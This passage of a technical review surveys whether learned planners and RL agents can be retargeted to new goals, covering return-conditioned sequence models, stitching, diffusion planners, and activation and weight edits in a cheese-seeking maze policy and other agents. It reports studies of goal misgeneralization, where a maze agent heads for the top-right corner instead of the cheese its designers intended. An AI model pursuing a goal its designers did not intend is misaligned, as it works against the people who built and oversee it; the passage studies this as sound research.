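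That network needs suitable training of its own. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) warns that poor training can make it accept impossible targets, and that more training of the same kind won't fix the problem by itself. The paper also shows that a target representing a set of states is infeasible only if every state in the set is. A vague goal is therefore less likely to be infeasible. For example, one wrong joint angle makes a full description of the robot at the door impossible, but "the robot is at the door" is still possible if the robot can be there in any posture.

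People who supply goals from outside can also choose impossible ones, and a tester could then wrongly conclude that the planner is rigid. *Aim Short to Reach Far* guards against this by taking each start and goal from the same recording, so at least one route between them is known to exist.

### What the input can and cannot express

In OGBench, a goal is normally a complete state, including the position of every joint and object. With that input, a user can't ask for one cube to be on the table while leaving the others unspecified, or ask the robot to stay away from a place. Jung and colleagues report a related limit for their robot policy, which does well outside its trained range but accepts only compact goal descriptions, not images or language.

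A more flexible goal format allows a more demanding test. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) give goals to their network as facts, such as "block 1 is on block 2". A goal can list one fact or many, and anything unlisted is free to vary. They trained the network on the results of a search similar to A*, using problems with fewer than 30 blocks. It then solved problems with 488 blocks without any search when acting. A policy whose goal input had one slot for each of 30 blocks could not have received those goals. However, this format describes only how things should end up, so it cannot express a requirement that the robot never lift block 3 along the way.

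Internal retargeting avoids the format, at a price:

| | Through the input | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | An input that carries goals, and a way to write the new goal in its format | Access to weights or activations, and a good idea of where the goal is stored |
| What a success can show | The whole system can pursue goals that its designers provided for | The machinery can serve a goal that has no input, and the edited part helps to set the goal |
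| What else could cause a failure | Unpractised pairs, a misleading score or an impossible goal | An edit in the wrong place, or one that damaged the network |

Suppose a maze agent's network can plan a route to any square, but its input has only three settings, one for each exit. A tester who changes only the input will find three goals and may conclude that the agent is limited to them. Finding the others would require editing the network. An agent that just switches between three stored routes would get the same score on the input test, even though it has no other goals to find.

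The agent may also have a goal that the input doesn't control. If every training maze had a coin beside the requested exit, the agent might have learned to pursue coins. In similar mazes, it would still go to whichever exit was requested. Moving the coin away from the exit would expose the problem, but there may be no input that stops the agent from pursuing coins.

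## Asking sequence models for returns and goals they have not seen

A user can also ask an agent for an amount of reward instead of a place to reach. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action in recordings of other agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The user controls it by entering the score the recording should end with.

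### Requesting a score

Each step of a recording becomes three items: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the return from that step on, without a discount. If an agent collected rewards of 0, 3 and 2, its returns-to-go were 5, 5 and 2. In training, the network reads the last few steps and predicts the action that the recorded agent took. To act, the trained model repeats a short loop:

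1. The user supplies a target return and the current state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the agent carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the target, adds the new state and returns to step 2.

The Decision Transformer can do better than most of its training data, even though it has no value function and doesn't compare actions before choosing one. In a task where an agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door, it trained on 10,000 recordings of random behaviour and succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 13.3% for a standard method that learns values. But a network that imitated the successful recordings scored 95.1%, so on this task the Decision Transformer may only have learned which recordings to copy. The transformer isn't essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RvS, a small ordinary network by Emmons and colleagues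 that takes a target return and matches the Decision Transformer on most standard walking and running tasks.

Changing the target return tests retargetability over only a narrow family of goals, because every request is for some amount of the same reward. If the corridor agent were a model of this kind, its owner could request a return of 1, for leaving by the bottom exit, or 0, for not doing so. The owner could not use a target return to specify leaving by the top exit.

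### What the model learns

Let β(a|s) be the probability that the recorded agents took action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action in those recordings that went on to earn R is:

P(a|s,R) = β(a|s) × P(R|s,a) / P(R|s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so P(a|s,R) is proportional to P(R|s,a) β(a|s). The model therefore weights each action by how often the recorded agents took it in state s and how often a return of R followed. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show that this distribution is the training target, and that a flexible enough network would learn it from unlimited data.

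If no recording earned R from state s, then P(R|s) is 0 and so is P(R|s,a) for every recorded action, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The network still produces an action, but nothing in its training determined which one.

Asking for a return that does occur in the data can also lead the model to choose a worse action. Suppose action A returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while action B always returns 5. In 100 recordings split evenly between the two actions, A returns 10 in about 5 and 0 in about 45, and B returns 5 in all 50. Every recording with a return of 10 contains action A, so a model asked for 10 always chooses A and gets an average return of 1. If the user asks for 5, the model chooses B and gets 5 every time.

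Here the user can fix the problem by requesting a lower return, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no request works. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both return 0 otherwise. The recorded agents chose the good action only 10% of the time. When the user requests 1, the model gives the good action a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad one an equal weight of 0.9 × 0.1. It therefore picks each half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Requesting 0 gives an even worse result.

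### When a request is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the model's average return can fall below the request. Let f(s) be the target return in state s, H the number of steps, and J(π_f) the average return of the policy that results, with each reward between 0 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state s₁, a fraction of at least α_f of the recorded behaviour earns exactly f(s₁).
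- **Near-determinism:** in every state, each action leads to one fixed reward and next state, except with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency:** the target falls by the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

Then, with unlimited data:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α_f + 2)H²

In a fully deterministic world, ε is 0, so the model's average return is at least what the user requested. If the request is also the best possible return, the policy is optimal. In the luck example, with payments divided by 10 to fit the theorem, ε is 0.1, α_f is 0.05 for the top payment, and H is 1. The bound is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 1.

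Even in a task without luck, the recordings may not cover good returns, because reaching one can require a long sequence of choices that the recorded agents seldom made. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic case in which the number of recordings needed grows like 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps, or about ten billion for a task of 20 steps. Methods that learn values avoid this because they need recordings of the individual steps, not of a whole successful run.

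### Do models deliver the return requested?

In an early study, Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated on every task they tried, and matched almost perfectly on some, including HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model scored higher than any game in its training data when asked to.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared several descendants of the Decision Transformer over a range of target returns and found large gaps between the returns requested and those achieved. On HalfCheetah, changing the target made almost no difference. The data may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues ran their HalfCheetah test with recordings from an agent that was still learning. Such recordings tend to cover many levels of skill.

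Yang and Zhang's remedy adds a Q-function, which estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. During training, they slightly raise or lower the requested return and penalize the network if the estimated value of its chosen action moves the opposite way. The resulting model followed requests much more closely. It also did well at running at specified speeds, a task it had not trained on, when they changed only the requested return. This goal was new, but it could be expressed as an amount of the old reward because HalfCheetah's reward depends mainly on speed.

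Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use a model that checks candidate actions against the request before acting. It generates candidates for several targets near the requested one, estimates each candidate's value, and takes the one whose value is closest to the request. When the researchers removed much of the high-return data, the model's results stayed closer to the requests than those of models without the check.

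This comparison of candidates is a small search, and it could help in the luck example. An accurate check would value A at 1 and B at 5, so a request of 10 would lead to B, provided B is among the candidates. If the model tries only targets between 9 and 11, every candidate is A. Both remedies also estimate value under the original reward, so neither allows a request for a different kind of reward.

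### From A to E

The same formula applies when the request is a place, with the goal g replacing R. Suppose some recordings go from A to B to C, and others from D to B to E. If a user puts the agent at A and asks for E, the agent has to stitch the two trips together at B, as in the trip from home to the station. No recording that starts at A reaches E, so P(E|A,a) is 0 for every action and the formula is again undefined. More recordings of the same two trips would not help.

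In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) trained ten Decision Transformers in a world with five states. The models differed only in their random starting weights. Each was tested on a start and goal that never appeared together in a recording. Three succeeded because they had learned to make the same move from that start whatever the goal was, and this move happened to be right. The other seven had learned to make the same move for that goal wherever they were, and this move was wrong. Ghugare and colleagues confirmed this by changing the input that each model seemed to ignore and checking that its action stayed the same. They then changed the recordings so that the right first move depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. In a slightly larger world, the same change reduced successes from ten to none.

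A model can pass a stitching test without using the goal. If every recording from A goes to B, an agent that always heads for B will pass the first stage of any test. A better test needs recordings of a second route out of A, so that the first move has to depend on the goal.

Standard benchmarks had a related flaw. Researchers often tested stitching on the mazes in D4RL, a popular collection of recordings, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the data. They made new recordings in which each agent stayed in its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions, and tested pairs from different regions. Both the Decision Transformer and RvS did poorly. Neither ten times more data nor extra layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

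### Remedies for stitching

Ghugare and colleagues propose changing the goal labels used in training. For example, a recorded step from A towards B has B as its goal. The method looks for another recording that passes near B, such as one that goes from D through B to E, and picks a later state from that recording, such as E, as the new goal. The step from A towards B then also counts as a step towards E. This improved both models on five of six maze tasks, and across ten environments it raised success by up to 2.5 times. It also helped with unseen returns, as in a task where each recorded agent collected one of two keys for a reward of 1 and the user asked for a return of 2.

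Relabelling that joins nearby points can teach a route through a wall, because two points on opposite sides of it are close in a straight line. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, found that models trained with such labels often tried to cross walls. They instead give the policy an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal as a third input. When acting, the model predicts the highest probability that the data support and conditions its action on that prediction. This method did better than relabelling on Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes.

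Lei and colleagues also adapted the method to tasks with rewards. These are some of the best scores for a four-legged robot in the D4RL mazes:

| Maze | Decision Transformer | Lei and colleagues' method | IQL, a method that learns values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 49.0 | 78.5 |
| Large | 0.0 | 38.2 | 53.5 |

The new method recovers much of the lost performance but still does worse than IQL. Most test pairs in these mazes occur in the data, though, so stitching alone can't explain the gaps.

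Learning values doesn't guarantee stitching either. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN updates its value estimate for each state from its estimate for the next one, so information can pass from one trip to another. DQN was nearly perfect with one box but failed completely with four. Agents sometimes carried one box ahead too early, which produced an arrangement that had not occurred in training.

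In an easier test, where the agent could solve the task without leaving familiar arrangements, methods that learn only from the outcomes of whole trips could also stitch. Enlarging the value networks helped more than changing the learning method. Ghugare and colleagues got a different result when they added layers, but their agents imitated fixed recordings, while these agents learned values and kept gathering experience.

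The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls poor stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer family. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that most remedies suit agents with a single task or goals described by a few numbers, and are harder to extend to many tasks with images.

### Planners that take a new objective when they act

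A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from examples. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) trains one on recorded behaviour to make a planner called Diffuser. Diffuser starts with a grid of random numbers, with one column for each time step, and gradually removes noise until the grid contains a plausible series of states and actions.

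The user can influence this process through a guidance function h, which scores whole plans. If p(τ) is the probability that the model gives to plan τ, guidance aims to draw plans from a new distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

Like the formula for return conditioning, Diffuser's formula multiplies how likely a plan is under the data, p, by how well it fits the request, h. The Decision Transformer learns both factors in training, whereas Diffuser learns only p and the user chooses h afterwards. To raise a reward, Diffuser adjusts the plan towards higher predicted reward each time it removes noise. To reach a place, it fixes the first and last states and generates the ones in between.

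Janner and colleagues tested this in mazes where a reference expert scores 100. Diffuser averaged 119.5 with one fixed goal and 129.4 with a new goal in every episode, without retraining. IQL fell from 47.0 to 16.9, even in a version trained for many goals. A conventional search using the maze's true rules scored only 21.5 with changing goals, so exact predictions weren't enough to score well.

On three block-stacking tasks, where a perfect score is 100, a single trained Diffuser scored 58.7 at building a tall tower, 45.6 at stacking blocks in a requested order and 58.9 at matching a new arrangement. CQL, a value-learning method, scored 24.4, 0 and 0. Diffuser fell well short of 100 even on the first task, which needed no guidance, so much of its shortfall on the other two probably reflects limited skill at stacking.

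Diffuser can also stitch paths together. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two where they crossed. Each round of noise removal only makes neighbouring time steps consistent with each other, but many rounds make the whole plan consistent. Diffuser can therefore produce a route from A to B to E, because each part appeared in training.

Guidance cannot produce a plan τ if p(τ) is zero, whatever h is, so the recordings still restrict what a user can request. Guidance also doesn't remove the problem of luck. Janner and colleagues let h grow exponentially with the total reward. In the luck example, if a plan includes the payment, plans in which A pays 10 get a weight of 0.05 × e¹⁰ and plans with B get 0.5 × e⁵. The planner would then choose A about 94% of the time.

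*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) later applied the idea to driving. Its planner can be told at run time to keep to a target speed, meet a comfort requirement or avoid collisions, without further training. But *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) points out that some other ways of guiding diffusion planners need expert demonstrations and retraining for each new task, so using diffusion is not enough for a planner to pass a retargeting test.

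### A bad request or a missing search?

In the luck example, the problem is the request. The user wanted a high average return but asked for a return of exactly 10. A perfect search for the action most likely to yield exactly 10 would also choose A, because B never yields 10. A request for 20 can't succeed, because neither action yields that much. The problem with the HalfCheetah models is that they hardly respond to the goal input.

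The example with the 90% and 10% chances of payment is different, because the request for 1 is sensible. Comparing the two actions would reveal the better one, but the model copies the recorded agents' preference for the worse one. The trip from A to E also has a clear and reachable goal. A search over the recorded steps would find the route through B, but the model fails because it doesn't join the two trips. Training can also join them, through learned values or new goal labels, so a model that reaches E may not have searched for the route.

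A tester can separate these causes by changing the goal at A and checking whether the first action changes when it should. If it doesn't, the model isn't using its goal input there. The tester can then split the trip by asking the model to go from A to B and, after clearing its history, from B to E. Both start-goal pairs occur in the recordings. If the model completes each half but fails when asked to go from A to E, it has the skills for the trip but can't combine them. If it fails on either half, the result doesn't yet show whether it can search.

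## Editing a goal inside a network: the maze experiment

When a planner has no input for the desired goal, the remaining option is to edit the network itself. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes, and changed where it went by overwriting a single activation. They left the weights unchanged, so whatever machinery takes the agent through a maze stayed the same.

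Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find activations that follow the cheese when it moves.
2. Copy in the same activations from other mazes, to check that they affect the agent's choices by carrying the cheese's location.
3. Overwrite one of them so that it marks a different place, and see where the agent goes.
4. Repeat the third step for every square, to map which targets work.

### An agent with two goals

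Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It trained on 100,000 generated mazes and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The agent always started in the bottom-left corner, and the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. An agent that learned to head for the top right would therefore have done almost as well as one that learned to look for cheese.

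When the cheese can be anywhere, the same agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to these two places part at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that knew three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

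- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short. The first distance mattered most for prediction. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

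The third distance is surprising, because following a line that runs through walls wouldn't help an agent reach the cheese quickly. The evidence for it is also weaker. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, each with a different size of cheese region, and Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 of them. A longer first or second distance made the agent less likely to pursue the cheese in all 13 networks, but a longer third distance did so in only nine.

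Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that a maze-trained network tended to move towards the top-right corner.

### Finding activations that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its output is a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out like the image. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all.

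Mini and colleagues compared these 128 channels on the same maze with the cheese in different places. In 11 of them, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They mainly edited one of these, channel 55. Several channels carry the cheese's location, so changing only one leaves the old location in the others.

### Copying activations from another maze

A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting what the agent does. To test whether these 11 channels affect the agent's behavior, Mini and colleagues used resampling. They ran the network on maze B and stored the channels' values. They then ran it on maze A and, halfway through the computation, replaced the channels' values with the stored ones. The later layers ran as usual.

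If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different their walls are. If the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the agent in maze A should act as if its own cheese were in that position.

Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly, but not only, by encoding where the cheese is.

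The 40% counts any change of action, so it doesn't measure how often redirection succeeded. Suppose the real cheese is up and the corner is to the right. If the copied values put the cheese far away, the agent may turn right only because the cheese no longer draws it upwards. In most of the example mazes where the copied values put the cheese at the bottom right, the agent went to the top right instead. Even if redirection always succeeded, the figure could fall short of 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, leaving the action unchanged.

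A second check compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time the measure was the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the first group had a larger effect when the cheese's location could differ. But even when the cheese was in the same place, replacing these channels had more effect than replacing the others, which shouldn't happen if they carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were fully accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. Much of a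 maze is corridor, where there is only one sensible way to go whatever the channels contain.

### Overwriting one activation

For the third step, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 each time the network chose an action. They chose that value after trying several on one maze. It is far outside the normal range, since real cheese usually produces about 0.6 in this channel. The channel's grid is coarser than the maze, which can be up to 25 squares wide. Each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares across, so the researchers could target a small area but not an exact square.

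The agent often went to the marked place and ignored the real cheese. Nobody had trained it to respond to such an edit, and the other 32,767 activations in that layer kept their usual values. But the agent ignored some marked places, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and in some mazes its most probable path didn't change.

Most of the targets also count as held out, since the network never trained with cheese outside the top-right block. But even the unedited agent reaches real cheese in many of those places, so the edit uses an ability that had already generalized beyond training.

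### Mapping every square

A few successful examples can't show how much of a maze the edit reaches, so Mini and colleagues scored every square as a target. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. For a path of t steps, with action aᵢ needed in state sᵢ, the normalized path probability is:

P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the agent walks straight to the target without a wrong step or a pause. It shrinks as the path gets longer, so a distant square would look hard to reach even for an agent that rarely makes a mistake. Taking the t-th root gives the geometric mean, a typical probability per step. If every step has probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the path has five steps or fifty. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2 everywhere.

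They drew the scores as a heatmap, a plan of the maze in which a stronger colour means a higher score. They removed the real cheese from these mazes to reduce variation, so the edited location had no cheese to compete with. On mazes of 13×13 squares, the averages were:

| Condition | What changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Nothing | Not stated |
| One channel | One activation in channel 55 set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
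| All 11 channels | One activation in each set to +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Ceiling | Real cheese placed at the target | Not stated, but higher than for any edit |

The paper shows the floor and ceiling as heatmaps without giving their averages. It does compare a seven-channel edit with the floor, by dividing the edited agent's score for a square by the unedited agent's. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance from the agent's usual route, so the edit helped even for remote targets.

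The small difference between 0.647 and 0.695 can matter over a whole path. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% of the time with all 11 edited.

An agent can also score well while failing at a critical step. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the agent makes the right move 99% of the time in the corridors but only 1% of the time at the single fork. It follows the path less than 1% of the time, yet it scores 0.79, which is above both averages in the table. The score can also understate success. An agent that stays put half the time and otherwise always moves correctly will arrive if it has enough time, but it scores only 0.5. The score is therefore more useful for comparing edits on the same maze than as a success rate, and a tester would also want to count how often the agent arrives.

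### Why some targets are harder to set

The heatmaps are strongest along the path from the start to the top-right corner. With seven channels edited, the score was roughly 0.9 for targets on that path and under 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. The high scores on the path are weak evidence of retargeting, because the unedited agent already takes that path.

The agent's other goal, reaching the corner, probably explains this. The edit changes the signal for cheese but leaves the pull of the corner in place. When the marked place is near the route to the corner, both goals lead the agent the same way for most of the distance. When it is far from that route, the agent has to turn off to reach it, and often continues to the corner instead. The agent is also less likely to go for real cheese that is far from the corner, so the edited signal seems to be subject to the same conditions as real cheese.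 Mini and colleagues could also strengthen the pull of the corner or weaken the pull of the cheese by adding or subtracting whole patterns of activations.

Scores were also lower in larger mazes. This may be partly the same effect, because a larger maze has more squares far from the path to the corner.

Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits that track cheese, beyond the 11 channels they found. This is plausible, since editing more channels helped even when they used larger values in the single channel. But the edits also put one large number into a grid where real cheese produces a patch of moderate values, and the later layers may respond less well to this imitation. To separate these explanations, someone could place real cheese at each target in a copy of the same maze, copy the natural values of the 11 channels,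 and compare the scores with those for moved cheese. Any remaining gap would have to come from information outside the 11 channels.

### What the edits leave undecided

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable, and say they can partially control the network. Their results support this for one kind of goal, reaching a place in a maze. Every successful edit to the cheese channels used the network's existing signal for where the cheese is, and the agent may only have acted as though the cheese were at the new location. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could make this agent avoid a place or visit two places in order.

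The experiment also carries out only part of what Wentworth meant by retargeting the search. Mini and colleagues found an internal representation of a target and changed its contents. They didn't find a search process that uses it, or trace how the later layers turn a location into moves.

At least two kinds of network would fit the results. One works out a route to the marked square but sometimes pursues a second goal instead. The other works out no route, but has learned to drift towards the top right and to take a side branch when the cheese signal is strong enough. The network takes some account of walls. In one pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer. So the agent isn't simply moving in the direction of the cheese, but a network could learn to recognize long detours without searching for a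 route.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, looks closer to the output and describes channels in the last convolutional layer that each favour a direction. When the values in channel 121 have a large sum, for example, the agent nearly always goes up. This was almost always the right way when the cheese was in its training region, but when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed it.

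The author then set the whole channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. Removing a misleading push towards the old goal can help an agent reach another goal, even when the edit contains no information about where that goal is. The author hypothesizes that many components each push the agent towards an action and the final layers add up these pushes. If so, the last stage of the network doesn't compare routes, although earlier layers might.

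Researchers have worked out more of the planning mechanism in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies channels in a Sokoban network that mark the squares from which the agent will later move up, down, left or right. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports edits to such a plan in another Sokoban agent. Where the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, the experimenters added an internal signal for "never step here" along the short route and a signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route. This edit changed the agent's plan but not its goal, because the boxes still had to end up on the same squares.

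### Later work on mazes and other agents

Recent studies have extended parts of the maze experiment, mostly with different methods or questions. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) found a case in which the usual way of building an edit fails. Their agent could reach a goal by an upper or a lower route, and took the upper one 43% of the time. They wanted to raise that figure without changing the weights. The usual method is to record activations on runs that take each route, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the network. This left the agent at 41%, and two more elaborate methods reached only 45% and 49%.

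The reason is that the agent has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the fork, runs that are about to go up and runs that are about to go down have the same observation, so the difference between their activations is zero. Differences appear only after the agent has moved, and by then they reflect where it is rather than what made it choose. Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which small change in activations would make the actions of the preferred route more probable. With that change added, the agent took the upper route 82% of the time, and its paths were hardly longer. With retrained weights, it took the upper route 86% of the time.

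Mini and colleagues didn't have this problem because their target was visible. Moving the cheese changes what the agent sees, so the activations differ before it makes any choice. The corridor agent's goal is built into its stored values, and nothing it observes would change if its owner wanted it to use the other exit, so there is no such difference to compare. Poupart and colleagues' method might help with the corridor agent because it needs only a score for each run, but so far their gridworld result concerns a preference between two routes to the same goal.

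The closest recent counterpart outside mazes is *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026). A person clicks on an object in the robot's camera image, and the method steers a frozen policy towards it by setting the strengths of a fixed collection of learned directions. One version repeatedly adjusts the strengths α to reduce

L(α) = ‖p(α) − p*‖² + λ‖α‖²

Here p* is the clicked target, p(α) is the position that the steered movement would reach, and the last term keeps the strengths small. In one example, the unsteered robot took the corn, but it completed the task when steered towards a monkey that someone had clicked on. In the maze, the experimenters marked a place once and left the network to find the way. With the robot, an outside procedure does some of the planning, because it compares possible movements with the target each time the policy runs. Success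 is therefore weaker evidence that the policy itself can pursue the new goal.

Other researchers have also used mazes to study how training produces goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the cheese maze to look for training methods that prevent the unwanted goal from forming. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. When two objects were placed in a maze, the agents still tended to favour features of the first object they learned to seek, even if the second stage of training had never rewarded those features. These preferences were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90%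 of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. An agent trained in several stages may therefore keep more than one old goal, and each could compete with an edited target as the corner does.

Researchers have had mixed results looking for an equally convenient signal in other agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, for a language model acting in grid worlds, copying one layer's activations from a run in which the agent or the goal had moved never changed the next action in 456 attempts. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that collects several keys in turn in the game Heist. It reports that the later convolutional layers use the same channels for every target, although some channels in the first layer each respond to one kind of object.

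## Agents in which no editable goal was found

The maze agent was a convenient subject because its target was a visible object and some of its activations tracked that object's position. Attempts to edit the goals of other agents have mostly failed or partly succeeded. In one attempt, Bush looked for an editable goal in the activations of a game-playing agent and found none, but could still change the agent's behavior by copying weights into it. Bush describes this work in *Searching for Goals* and gives more detail on the goals tested in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*.

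### An agent with many things to do

The game is Craftax, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for a long list of achievements, and to complete them it has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and craft tools. Many achievements have prerequisites. A pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush chose Craftax because the ability to reason about goals would be very useful there. An agent can work towards a distant achievement through nearer goals, and skills such as fighting and navigation are useful for many different goals.

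The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that reads a store of past observations. It trained for 1 billion steps. It has no goal input, and the game doesn't specify which achievement to pursue next. If the agent picks one and plans towards it, its choice might be encoded as a pattern of activations, and changing that pattern might change the choice.

### Probes and their baselines

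Bush searched for such a pattern with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations h and gives each possible answer k a score:

score(k) = wₖ · h

The probe learns a list of numbers wₖ for each answer and predicts the answer with the highest score. Bush trained probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view that it would interact with. If the activations encode a goal such as "gather coal", the list for coal may show the direction in which they encode it. Adding a multiple of that list to h might then make the agent look for coal.

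Probes trained on the agent's activations were very accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next step obvious. For example, an agent with no wood that is standing beside a tree will probably gather wood, which one can predict without knowing its goals. Adding the probe directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

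Without this input-only baseline, the high accuracy would have looked like evidence of a goal. The same comparison gave the opposite result in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush's earlier work with colleagues on a Sokoban agent. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the activations for a single square did far better than probes on the observation. Including the eight neighbouring squares helped the observation probes a great deal but hardly helped the activation probes. So the network had already computed information that is hard to read off the board, and had stored it square by square.

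Each probe needs its own baseline, because the comparison can also give different results for two targets in the same experiment. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on a model's activations with predictors that see only the prompt. The activations added at most 3 percentage points for predicting whether an answer would be correct, which was within the noise, but 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up.

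A tie with the baseline is weaker evidence than Bush's discussion suggests. Bush writes that the activations contain no additional information about goals, but two probes can both be right 90% of the time and make their mistakes on different occasions. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a stricter comparison. One probe receives the baseline input B with zeros in place of the activations, and another receives B together with the activations h. The gain from the activations is

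H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the target Y when a probe of the permitted kind makes the prediction. In Craftax, the most informative moments are those when the observation leaves the next step open, such as when a tree and a rock are equally close. If such moments are rare, a goal representation could settle every one of them and barely raise the average accuracy. A tester could score the probes on those moments alone.

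### Copying weights from a retrained agent

Bush then turned to the weights. Even an agent that doesn't store its current goal in its activations might have weights that judge how good each action is for a particular goal. The method comes from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), where its name is grafting. It compares a model before and after further training, and gives the old model the new values of only some weights:

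θ_grafted = γ × θ_new + (1 − γ) × θ_old

Here γ is 1 for each weight to be copied and 0 for every other weight. Bush's version has four steps:

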